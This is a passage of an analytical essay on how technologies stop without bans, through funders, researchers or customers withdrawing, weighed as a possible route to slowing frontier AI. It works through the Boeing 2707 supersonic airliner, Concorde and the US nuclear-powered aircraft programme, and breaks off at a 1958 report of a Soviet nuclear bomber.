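# How technologies die when researchers and funders withdraw, and whether frontier AI could be slowed that way

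## How a technology can stop without being banned

A technology can stop advancing even though it is still legal to work on. Customers may not order the product, a government may stop funding it, or the scientists who could do the work may choose other problems. Supersonic airliners lost public money and orders, nuclear-powered aircraft lost their military purpose, and some biologists have held back from gain-of-function experiments, which can make a virus or bacterium spread more easily or cause worse disease.

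People now ask whether something similar could happen to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors). Laws to halt this work look hard to pass because companies and countries compete over it. Yet some of the people doing the work are uneasy about it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing it. If such laws are slow to come, could the field still slow down because researchers refuse to do the work or investors refuse to fund it? There are many supposed precedents, but most combine several kinds of ending, which need to be separated first.

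### Withdrawal, ban, supersession and failure

Suppose a dozen laboratories are working on a pill that lets people get by on two hours of sleep.

A ban is a law that prohibits developing or using a technology and penalizes anyone who does. If a legislature bans a pill, for example, producing or testing it becomes a crime, the police raid one or two laboratories, and the rest close.

Withdrawal occurs when a technology ends or slows because researchers, funders or customers stop supplying effort or money, though no law forbids the work. For example, chemists developing a pill to replace sleep might come to dislike what employers would do with it and move to other projects. The foundation that pays them might lose interest, or the public might decide it would rather sleep.

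Supersession occurs when a technology dies out because another does the same job better or more cheaply. For example, people might no longer need a pill because a rival firm sells a headband that has the same effect at a tenth of the price.

Technical failure is simpler. Volunteers collapse after nine days, and no change to the chemistry helps.

The word "withdrawal" is best reserved for cases where people left a technology that worked, or might well have worked, before anything better had arrived. The boundary can be unclear, because funders also leave technologies that fail. If investors stop funding a pill because volunteers in its trials keep collapsing, the pill's chemistry ended it, not the investors' decision. The motive for withdrawal can vary. A chemist who leaves out of conscience and an investor who leaves because the returns are poor have both withdrawn, although only the chemist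 is much of a precedent for people who hope to slow a profitable technology.

Stopping also doesn't have to be permanent. A technology is dormant when almost nobody works on it but the knowledge needed to resume survives. If the chemists kept their notebooks, and a few are still willing to explain them, a new investor could have the sleep pill back in trials within a few years.

### What a technology needs

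The pill needs skilled people, money, customers and permission. A project that loses any one of these can stop with the other three intact.

Researchers can halt their own work. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that early researchers on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, organised a moratorium (an agreed temporary halt) on their own work. Funders can also withdraw while scientists are still willing to continue. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives the example of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). In the early 1990s, DARPA cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more applied computing. Customers can also refuse to buy, and an aircraft maker's engineers cannot make up for a lack of orders from airlines.

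Permission includes the consent of an ethics board, a licensing office or a university, as well as legal permission. A mistaken belief that a technology is banned can also stop people from pursuing it. According to Maas, inventors and investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they thought, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them.

A funder's conditions fall between withdrawal and a ban, since they bind only those who take the money. In March 1997, soon after the news that Scottish scientists had cloned a sheep named Dolly, President Bill Clinton barred federal agencies from supporting, funding or undertaking the cloning of human beings. The order did not cover private money, so Clinton could only urge foundations, universities and companies to observe a voluntary moratorium (White House, *Remarks by the President on Cloning*, 1997). Later that year he announced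 a bill to prohibit anyone, public or private, from using the technique to create a child (Clinton, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). Without such a law, only biologists who depended on federal grants faced something close to a ban.

The effect of such a funding condition depends on who else is paying for the research. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a 1996 US measure that barred federal funding for research in which scientists create, destroy or harm human embryos. Private funders continued their support, several US states provided money to keep the research from moving abroad, and work on embryonic stem cells continued.

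Karpf, in *the myth of technological inevitability*, reviews the technology magazine *Wired* from 1997 to 2002 and finds many writers certain that a rogue laboratory would soon clone a human. A February 2001 cover story predicted it within twelve months. It did not happen, which Karpf attributes to practical obstacles. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts. A secret human cloning project would have needed a whole team willing to lie to its ethics board and risk its careers, and private investors seldom fund science that uncertain. Sandberg points out that most countries also banned human cloning, and thinks the restriction held because so few people wanted it. Because human cloning lacked public money, permission and customers all at once, it is a poor case for judging the effect of losing any one of them.

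### A test in two questions

To sort the cases, it helps to ask whether the work would have stopped without a law and whether it would have continued if the money had stayed.

| Stopped even with no law? | Continued had the money stayed? | Likely reading | The sleep pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Withdrawal by funders or customers | The foundation stops paying and the laboratories close |
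| Yes | No | Withdrawal by researchers, supersession or technical failure | The chemists leave, the headband wins, or volunteers collapse |
| No | No | Ban | The police would close any laboratory, however rich |
| No | Yes | A law that worked by cutting off money | A statute bars public grants and no private backer appears |

The best evidence on the legal question usually comes from places where the law did not apply. If work also stopped in countries that never prohibited it, the prohibition was probably not the main cause. The funding question is harder to answer because funders have reasons for withdrawing. Asking whether the pill would have survived with its funding intact means imagining that the funder stayed and everything else was the same, including the collapsing volunteers. A "yes" to the legal question and a "no" to the funding question still leave three possible explanations,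 which only the details of the case can separate.

### What the collections of cases contain

Maas has been collecting cases of what he calls restraint, a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. In an undated comment, he said the survey had about 160 candidate cases, but that the list was preliminary and many entries needed much more analysis.

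The published cases vary widely. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early internet-like network. The United States abandoned Project Westford, a plan to keep radio communications working by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

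The two questions sort the cases in this sample into different groups. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, so those belong with the bans, as do the shoguns' firearms. OGAS looks like withdrawal by a funder. The flying shuttle fits none of these groups, because people can't withdraw from work that hasn't begun. In many of the military cases, a single government was the funder, customer and regulator, so a technology would lose all three at once if that government lost interest. Maas lists such single institutional ownership among the features that seem to have helped past restraint, along with public aversion and a long wait for an uncertain payoff with nothing profitable to sell in the meantime. He finds all of these features weaker or absent in AI.

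The research group AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held off because it would harm others. That definition excludes technologies that were superseded or failed technically. The group's running list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases it has investigated and many more it has not yet studied.

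The nearest case to pure withdrawal is a form of geoengineering that would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) for AI Impacts, puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006, a taboo kept the subject out of the journals, and scientists published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than fifty a year. But Heninger counts only two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, funding agencies followed their lead, and environmental groups lobbied governments and advisory committees against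 the particular experiments. Governments would not deploy something that nobody had tested, and opponents resisted the tests partly because nobody had shown that it was safe.

Rules played a much larger part in the other two cases, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Italy banned nuclear power, and AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant tenfold in the United States. France kept building plants, which is some evidence that the rules made the difference. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. The obstacle was the ethics boards that must approve medical research, because their members can expect blame if a trial goes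 badly but very little credit if it goes well.

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (AI Impacts, April 2023), Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from all three. Social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is young and small, as Crutzen's effect on geoengineering suggests. Limiting deployment also slows development, because builders learn to make things cheaply by making a lot of them. Nuclear plants got cheaper with each doubling of capacity until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, leaving builders fewer chances to learn.

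Korzekwa expects some of this to carry over to AI, but warns that the timing is different. The taboo on geoengineering took hold when the field barely existed, whereas a great many people have already built careers in AI. The three cases also offer limited evidence about withdrawal, because researchers and funders were mainly responsible for the halt in only one of them, and even there governments helped stop the experiments.

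### Is technological progress inevitable?

These collections bear on a dispute about whether people can refuse a useful technology at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom carefully stated the view that technology is inevitable, in what Sandberg quotes as the "technology completion conjecture": unless research effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify when this will happen.

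Grace makes several arguments against the inevitability view. The first is that the world pursues hardly any of the technologies it could. People don't build machines that are useless to their owners, and an AI system that would probably destroy its builders is useless in this sense. Concern for safety or ethics has also made many valuable technologies move far more slowly than they could have. Grace's examples include geoengineering, human genetic modification, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators barred human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

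Other technologies stalled although nobody was trying to slow them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. If economic forces were as strong as people assume, we would expect someone to have tried sooner. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic pressures "feebler than commonly thought".

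What about rivals, though? If one side holds back, surely the other builds. Grace answers with a small game. Two players each decide whether to build, and building costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. So far this is an arms race, and each player does better by building whatever the other does. Now add a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys everything, costing each player 10. The expected payoffs become:

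- both hold back: 0 each
- one builds: −1 for the builder, −10 for the other
- both build: −6 each

Each player now does best by copying the other. If the other player builds, building scores −6 and holding back scores −10. If the other holds back, holding back scores 0 and building scores −1. With these stakes, the pattern holds for any chance of destruction between 45 and 90 per cent. Below that range building is always the better choice, and above it holding back always is. The numbers are invented, as Grace says, but the game shows that the players' best choice depends on how dangerous they believe the technology to be, as well as on competition.

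Grace makes a strong case against the claim that every valuable technology arrives as soon as it can. The case that withdrawal by researchers and funders can stop a technology is weaker, because several of the best examples, including strep A vaccines, involve a regulator with legal powers. Grace's examples also don't refute Bostrom's conjecture, which allows for delays such as penicillin arriving eleven years late.

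### The objection that nobody wanted them anyway

Perhaps most of the restrained technologies offered little economic advantage. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue this in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs and so has an interest in the conclusion. They say restraint is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. Their examples are nuclear power, which countries can give up because they can burn coal and gas, and nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built. They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive edge, so a single generation of restraint shows little.

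Some entries on the lists do look like ordinary commercial defeats. Maas suggests that early electric cars lost ground in the United States because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Batteries that could not match a tank of petrol seem a likelier cause, which would make this a case of supersession. The same objection may also apply to AI Impacts' own cases. Korzekwa's largest doubt about them is that a technology can be worth trillions to the world but little to any firm that could build it. Pfizer, for example, might have saved many lives with a faster vaccine trial without earning much more from the vaccine, in which case it had little financial incentive to run one.

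But this objection has two weaknesses. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that it is unfalsifiable, because whenever people leave a technology unbuilt, a defender can declare that it offered no decisive advantage. To make it testable, we can ask whether anyone with the means to build the technology expected, at the time, to gain by it. The other weakness is that the failed attempts at control cited by Barnett and colleagues are nearly all bans. Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from leaking abroad, and the US government could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s. In both cases, governments were trying to stop willing makers from supplying willing buyers. These cases are good evidence about prohibition, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the makers themselves are unwilling.

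Maas also gives a reason to doubt that restraint is rare. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms control that failed, but proposals that never got past planning get little mention, if any. Later readers then tend to assume that an abandoned idea could never have worked, and that its developers would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas therefore thinks the survey probably undercounts cases of restraint.

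The point is fair, but it proves little by itself. Some of the proposals were surely forgotten because they were hopeless, and those are not evidence of restraint. Even a complete list of unbuilt technologies would not show how often people resist temptation, because no one has made a matching list of the tempting technologies that people did build.

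## Supersonic airliners and the loss of public money and orders

In the 1960s, several governments funded supersonic airliners. Britain and France built Concorde together, the Soviet Union built the Tu-144, and Boeing designed the 2707 for the US government. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. The other two aircraft flew, so their histories give some idea of what would have happened to the 2707 if Congress had kept funding it.

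### Who would pay for the Boeing 2707

On 4 June 1963 the airline Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes. President John F. Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport, or SST, the next day. He and his advisers feared losing the market for long-distance aircraft. His proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, but the institute had found "no economic justification" for the programme.

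Kennedy offered to pay 75 per cent of the cost, up to $750 million, and expected industry to pay the rest. Within two weeks, four aerospace companies told the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which ran the programme, that they doubted they could take part on those terms. Development would cost more than the combined net worth of the company divisions doing the work, and nobody expected a profit for 15 years. The government eventually raised its share to 90 per cent. Bugos (1976) notes in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* that private industry never agreed to finance the aircraft alone. The airlines had just spent several billion dollars on their first jets, and Bugos thinks they would have preferred to wait at least another 10 to 15 years.

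Airlines placed orders for 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, an online history of Washington State, where Boeing was based. But the orders began before the government had chosen a design, so they are better evidence of airlines' fear of being left behind than of what they would have paid.

The government hoped to recover its planned investment of $1.3 billion through royalties. A member of the House pointed out in the Congressional Record (1971) that Boeing would owe royalties only on an aircraft that met criteria such as titanium construction and a cruising speed of at least Mach 2.2 (2.2 times the speed of sound). If Boeing and the airlines settled on a more modest design that didn't meet them, the public would get nothing back.

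### Why the aircraft got louder

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a bang, called a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft throughout its supersonic flight, along a strip tens of miles wide. Kennedy's proposal therefore limited the boom's pressure, measured in pounds per square foot, and compared booms of around 2.5 to "close range thunder or explosion".

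Boeing won the contract largely with a swing wing, which would spread out for take-off and fold back for fast flight. The machinery to hold and move the wing turned out to be too heavy, and in October 1968 Boeing replaced the swing wing with a fixed wing much like the one Lockheed had proposed in its losing bid. The FAA could now accept a less economical aircraft, accept a larger and louder one, or cancel the project, and it chose the larger aircraft.

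| | Kennedy's 1963 target | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 lb | 750,000 lb |
| Boom while cruising | under 1.5 lb per sq ft | 2 lb per sq ft |
| Boom while accelerating | under 2 lb per sq ft | 3.5 lb per sq ft |

These figures come from *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history that plainly sides with the aircraft's opponents. Bugos also links the change of wing to a louder boom, probably by 40 per cent.

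The FAA had already tested how people would react in 1964, when it subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, weaker than those either design would have produced. Afterwards, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate them. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 claimed for broken glass and plaster. The programme's director still maintained in 1968 that the public would come to accept the boom. Perhaps most people would have, but if a quarter of the country had not, that would still have been a great many voters.

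### William Shurcliff's campaign

In March 1967 William Shurcliff, who helped run an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and John Edsall, a Harvard biologist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom to bring the issue to the public. Shurcliff ran the league from home, working four or five hours most weekday evenings, and it grew to about 4,000 members. It sent some 200 newspapers press releases and maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create. Shurcliff's paperback handbook sold more than 100,000 copies, and another 10,000 were mailed to congressmen, airline officials and others he thought should see it.

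Specialists then added their own objections, many of them economic. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a panel that confidentially advised President Richard Nixon to end the contracts, told Congress that the aircraft would be as loud at take-off as fifty jumbo jets leaving at once. The economist George Eads drew a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the project than they would earn from its subcontracts. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project.

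None of these people were designing the aircraft, so they could not have stopped it by leaving. Most of the experts inside the administration who had doubts kept quiet. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had recommended against the subsidy in March 1969. After Nixon decided to continue, DuBridge told a congressman, "I am a soldier," and defended the decision. The American case is therefore a precedent for scientists persuading a funder to withdraw, but much weaker evidence that scientists can stop a project by refusing to work on it.

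### How Congress ended the funding

Nixon commissioned two reviews of the programme when he took office in 1969, and both were unfavourable. One panel found that the foreign competition that had prompted the programme was not emerging, because Concorde looked uneconomic. Nixon went ahead anyway that September, and Congress approved the money by a wide margin.

The project then lost its support within a year. In May 1970 the House approved the next instalment of funding by only 176 votes to 172, and on 3 December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. The Eno Center for Transportation's *A Note About the Fiscal 1971 Act* (2023) explains that the two chambers could not agree on a transport budget, so they passed a stopgap law that funded the project until the end of March.

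Both chambers had to vote again when the stopgap funding was about to expire. On 18 March 1971 the House voted 218 to 204 against further funds, then confirmed the decision by 215 to 204 on a roll call, as N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. The House amendment removed $134 million for prototypes, according to *SST I*, an entry in the environmental group LCV's scorecard of votes. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money. The law that followed on 30 March funded the rest of the transport department but not the SST.

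Nixon's supporters tried to revive the project in May with $85.3 million (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*), but the Senate removed the money by 58 votes to 37. It then voted 92 to 3 to make termination payments to the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The government had spent nearly a billion dollars. HistoryLink puts the resulting layoffs at 7,500.

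In the March votes, three senators or six representatives could have reversed the result in their own chamber by changing sides. With margins that narrow, the campaign owed its win partly to lucky timing. The economy was weak, the budget was tight, and the environment had just become an election issue. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that testimony about the aircraft's poor economics was decisive.

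### What a seat would have cost

Much of that testimony concerned fuel. Laurence Moss, an engineer who helped to organise the opposition in Washington, calculated that a 300-seat SST would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat for every mile it flew, about twice as much as Boeing's 747 jumbo jet. Over 4,000 miles, the range Kennedy had asked for, this gives:

- SST: 0.33 × 4,000 = 1,320 pounds of fuel per seat
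- 747: half as much, or about 660 pounds per seat

Each one-cent rise in the price of a pound of fuel would therefore have added about $13 to the cost of flying an SST seat and less than $7 to the cost of flying a 747 seat. A full SST would have burned as much fuel per passenger as a half-empty 747.

The SST's supporters replied that a faster aircraft can make more trips. The Department of Transportation multiplied cruising speed by the number of seats and concluded that the SST would be twice as productive as a 747. Since the SST would fly about three times as fast, this implies that it had about two-thirds as many seats. But the calculation leaves out the time an aircraft spends taxiing, loading and refuelling. If each aircraft spends two hours on the ground per trip, the SST completes a 4,000-mile trip in 4.2 hours at 1,800 miles an hour, and the 747 takes 8.7 hours at 600 miles an hour.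 The SST then makes about twice as many trips, not three times as many, and is about 1.4 times as productive. Any realistic ground time would also reduce its advantage.

An SST could still have paid its way if enough passengers would pay extra to save four hours. Concorde put that to the test.

### Concorde and the Tu-144

Britain and France had committed themselves to Concorde by treaty in 1962, when they expected it to cost £70 million. Neither government could drop it as easily as Congress could drop a line from an annual budget. They kept paying, and Concorde first flew in March 1969.

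The airlines withdrew instead. At one point 16 customers held options on 74 Concordes, but the manufacturers built only 20, including 14 for commercial service. British Airways and Air France, both national airlines, began scheduled flights in January 1976. By some accounts they eventually made money on Concorde, though British and French taxpayers had paid to develop it. Its only fatal crash came in 2000, and British Airways flew the last commercial service on 24 October 2003.

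The Soviet Tu-144, the first supersonic airliner to fly, did not depend on private orders because the state funded it, built it and ran the airline. One crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the type later carried passengers only briefly. Government funding can get such an aircraft into the air, but it does not make the aircraft practical for an airline to operate.

These two aircraft help to show whether the 2707 would have continued if it had kept its funding. With another few years of public money, Boeing would very probably have flown its prototypes, but a large fleet is much less likely. The 2707 would have carried more people than Concorde and flown faster, which might have attracted more buyers, but it also needed many more to repay its larger development cost. Congress ended a programme that customers might well have ended a few years later. The cancellation still counts as withdrawal,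 but it is weak evidence that a funder can stop a technology that has willing buyers.

### The rule against supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, after opinion surveys found that people thought the jets too noisy (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). The ban could also help explain the outcome in the United States, but it did not end the Boeing programme, which Congress had cancelled two years earlier.

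Yet people can act on a rule before it exists. When Nixon continued the programme in September 1969, the transport secretary promised that the aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. The FAA had based many of its market forecasts on the assumption that it would. By the time Congress voted, anyone who took the promise seriously expected an aircraft for ocean routes only, with fewer potential sales to cover the cost of development. Some officials evidently did not take it seriously. In 1970, Nixon told a group of schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half.

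The American rule did not apply over the Atlantic, where airlines could fly Concorde at full speed, but they still wanted very few. This suggests that poor economics would have kept supersonic fleets small even without the rule. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because an aircraft that could also fly at supersonic speed from New York to Los Angeles would have sold in larger numbers, making each one cheaper. After 1973, any company planning a successor had to do without the domestic American market.

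The withdrawal of funding seems to have ended the Boeing 2707, and a ban on supersonic flights over the United States then helped keep other aircraft from replacing it. Public dislike of the sonic boom helped cause both. *The Supersonic Transport* gives Shurcliff more credit than anyone else for making those flights impossible. If that is right, the campaign's most lasting achievement was the ban, which did not need a new majority vote each year to stay in force.

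### The return of supersonic flight

NASA kept working on supersonic airliners. From 1990 to 1999 it ran another programme to prepare the technology for a 300-seat aircraft that would cruise at Mach 2.4. It hoped that industry would decide by 2002 whether to build one, but the aircraft never got beyond studies. Supersonic passenger travel stopped when Concorde retired, but NASA and companies that build military jets kept the knowledge behind it.

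NASA is now trying to solve the sonic boom problem with the X-59, an experimental aircraft that Lockheed Martin built to fly supersonically without a loud bang. *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the aircraft first passed the speed of sound in June 2026, reaching Mach 1.1 over California. It had made more than 40 flights by the end of October, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA took ownership of the aircraft in November, and the next stage is to test how quiet it is.

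The legal obstacle is also weakening. An executive order directs the FAA to finalise noise standards for supersonic aircraft by mid-2027, and the agency proposed interim standards on 30 June 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). The proposal would replace the outright ban with a noise limit. The House had passed a bill with the same aim by early June (Tech Times, 2026, *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban*). The 1973 ban still applies until a final rule or a new law takes effect.

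The withdrawal of 1971 did not destroy the technology, and the ban on supersonic flight over land, which is still in force, may soon be lifted. Yet more than 55 years after the votes in Congress, and 23 years after Concorde's last commercial flight, no airline sells tickets for supersonic flights. A quieter sonic boom would open up routes over land, but airlines would still have to pay for the fuel.

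Boom Supersonic is the company closest to offering a replacement. It has flown a small demonstrator, the XB-1, and plans an airliner called Overture that would cruise at Mach 1.7. Boom was aiming for 2029, but United Airlines chief executive Scott Kirby said in October 2026 that "it's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). In November Boom ran the core of its new engine for the first time. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the same core will also drive gas turbines for AI data centres, which have come before the airliner. Boom Supersonic (2026) has announced a factory to produce two gigawatts of these turbines a year. Sixty years ago Boeing needed US government money to fund the years before an airliner could earn anything, and Boom hopes to fund them by selling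 electricity generators.

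## Nuclear-powered aircraft and the loss of a military purpose

Unlike the supersonic airliner that Boeing hoped to sell to airlines, a nuclear-powered aircraft had only one likely customer, the armed forces. From 1946 to 1961, the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology, tried to develop a bomber that could stay up for days and reach any target without refuelling. The programme never flew an aircraft on nuclear power, and a 1963 review by GAO, Congress's auditor, put its total cost at $1,040 million.

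### How a reactor was to drive a jet engine

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and sends it through a turbine and out of the back. If a reactor supplies the heat instead, the aircraft can stay in the air for about as long as its crew can keep working.

General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which compressed air passes through the reactor and picks up heat from the fuel elements. Pratt & Whitney worked on the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carries heat from the reactor to a second loop. That loop runs to radiators inside the engine, which heat the air.

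The direct cycle was simpler, but air carries heat away poorly, so it needed a large reactor with a large hot surface. A larger reactor needs much more shielding. If the shield is three feet thick, doubling the radius of a spherical reactor from 1.5 feet to 3 feet more than doubles the volume of shielding. Liquid metal allowed a smaller reactor and a lighter aircraft. But as late as 1959 the AEC noted that nobody had used the chosen coolant in a reactor, that the structural alloy was still under development, and that Pratt & Whitney had never built a reactor.

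Both designs also had to run extremely hot. General Electric expected an engine to produce about 26,000 pounds of thrust with air entering the turbine at 1,500°F, and a version with better fuel elements to produce about 42,000 pounds with air at 1,700°F. Much of the programme was a search for materials that could withstand the highest of these temperatures.

The crew also needed protection from radiation, and a heavy shield is harder to carry in an aircraft than in a submarine. A shield thick enough to make the reactor safe from every side would have weighed too much, so designers put part of it around the reactor and the rest around the cabin. *Details on the NX2*, an online copy of a magazine article from the period, gives 50 to 500 pounds of shielding for every cubic foot of cabin. At that rate, a cabin measuring 5 by 5 by 8 feet would need between 10,000 and 100,000 pounds. Dividing the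 shield also left the rest of the aircraft exposed to radiation, which makes rubber lose its elasticity and turns lubricants gummy, so engineers had to test tyres, oils and insulation as well as reactors.

### Fifteen years of changing plans

The early studies concluded that nuclear flight was feasible, and in November 1951 General Electric estimated that it could deliver an engine by about May 1956. The programme nearly ended in April 1953, when the National Security Council decided that national security did not require it and the Pentagon removed its funding for the following year. The Air Force kept it going with money left over from earlier budgets. By November 1954 the Air Force and the AEC were telling General Electric that the need was urgent.

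They now wanted a bomber that would cruise on nuclear power and burn ordinary fuel for a supersonic dash to the target. Detailed design showed that, with the available materials, the bomber would be heavier than planned and its dash shorter, and the government cancelled that version in December 1956. GAO lists eight successive sets of aims between April 1952 and March 1961. The plans changed after some construction had begun. In Idaho, the AEC spent $8 million on a hangar and test buildings that it used only for storage. In Georgia, the Air Force paid about $400,000 for two bridges and an unfinished road to a laboratory that was never built.

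The engineers did make progress. In November 1954 the Aircraft Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced power at the temperatures a turbojet needs, apparently the first reactor to do so, though it drove no engine. In January 1956 General Electric ran a turbojet on the ground using only heat from a reactor. By January 1961 it had started two turbojets and brought them up to normal operating range without chemical fuel. The NB-36H, a converted bomber, made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957 to test shielding. It carried a working reactor, but its ordinary engines powered every flight.

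The first nuclear-powered flight kept receding:

| Date of plan | First nuclear flight expected |
|---|---|
| April 1952 | late 1956 |
| September 1955 | second half of 1960 |
| April 1957 | late 1963 or 1964 |
| July 1960 | mid-1965 |

Over eight years the flight had gone from being about four and a half years away to being about five years away.

Herbert York, a physicist who directed research and engineering at the Pentagon, blamed the hurry to fly. In a July 1959 assessment quoted by GAO, he said that most of the money had been spent on short cuts to an early flight and very little on a reactor that might perform well. After 13 years, the programme was still at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly". York wanted to postpone any flight and concentrate on better reactors.

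Supporters of an early flight replied, correctly, that aviation has always advanced in steps and that first prototypes always perform poorly. The AEC's scientific advisers agreed that General Electric could already build an engine to fly an experimental aircraft. But a poor prototype is worth paying for only if someone wants the aircraft it leads to. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, said that nuclear aircraft had considerable military potential but that they could not state a military requirement for one.

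### Why the programme ended in 1961

President Dwight Eisenhower's last budget, in January 1961, halved the programme by funding only one of the two engines, without specifying which. John F. Kennedy cancelled the rest on 28 March in the *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Two days later the Air Force and the AEC began telling their contractors to stop. Engineers leaving played no part in the cancellation. The contractors still had more than 7,000 people on the programme, and several manufacturers protested loudly, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*.

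Other weapons had already taken over much of the nuclear aircraft's job. Time reported in 1958 that Pentagon planners thought a nuclear engine offered only endurance, that refuelling in flight already gave ordinary jets most of that, and that missiles would soon make both kinds of aircraft obsolete. In his message, Kennedy raised the planned fleet of missile-carrying Polaris submarines from 19 to 29. He also asked for the means to keep one-eighth of the heavy bombers in the air at any time, and for more money for Skybolt, a missile those bombers could launch from 1,000 miles away. Bombers burning ordinary jet fuel would thus take over the last mission the Air Force had found for the nuclear aircraft, in 1958, which was to stay in the air continuously and launch missiles.

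Missiles can't be the whole explanation, though. They also weakened the case for the B-70, a conventionally fuelled bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, and Kennedy cited them when he decided not to put it into service. Yet he kept a few B-70 prototypes, at a total cost of $1.3 billion, in case the country later needed such a bomber. The nuclear aircraft didn't receive even this limited support, most likely because it was much further from working. Missiles had made a working nuclear aircraft less valuable, and the shielding and materials problems made one look distant and expensive.

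Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first defence secretary, thought that even if everything had gone right with the nuclear-powered aircraft, "it still would have been a bum airplane". Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* opens with this remark.

The government was the only customer, so one presidential decision could end the programme. It survived attempts to cancel it in 1953, by the National Security Council, and again in 1958, because the government was divided. The Air Force wanted the aircraft, the Navy wanted a seaplane version, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed for a firm date for the first flight. A single source of money makes withdrawal possible, but officials who want to withdraw must still overcome opposition from other officials.

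The programme was also finding it harder to get permission to fly. In 1957 an official committee on hazards advised against peacetime nuclear-powered flights over the continental United States if a crash could release significant radioactivity. A year later the AEC, which was paying for half the programme, ruled out testing the aircraft from its Idaho site. These were decisions by sponsors and advisers, and no law banned the work.

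The programme's funder left largely because missiles and refuelled bombers did the same job better and more cheaply. On the two-question test, the case looks like withdrawal by a funder, since General Electric would probably have kept working towards its 1965 flight if the money had continued. But because the technology was superseded, the programme is a weak precedent for giving up a technology that its sponsors still badly want.

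### The Soviet bomber that did not exist

On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week ran the headline "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". It printed sketches of the aircraft with its dimensions, and reported that observers had seen it flying near Moscow. The magazine's editorial blamed American leaders for timidity and penny-pinching.

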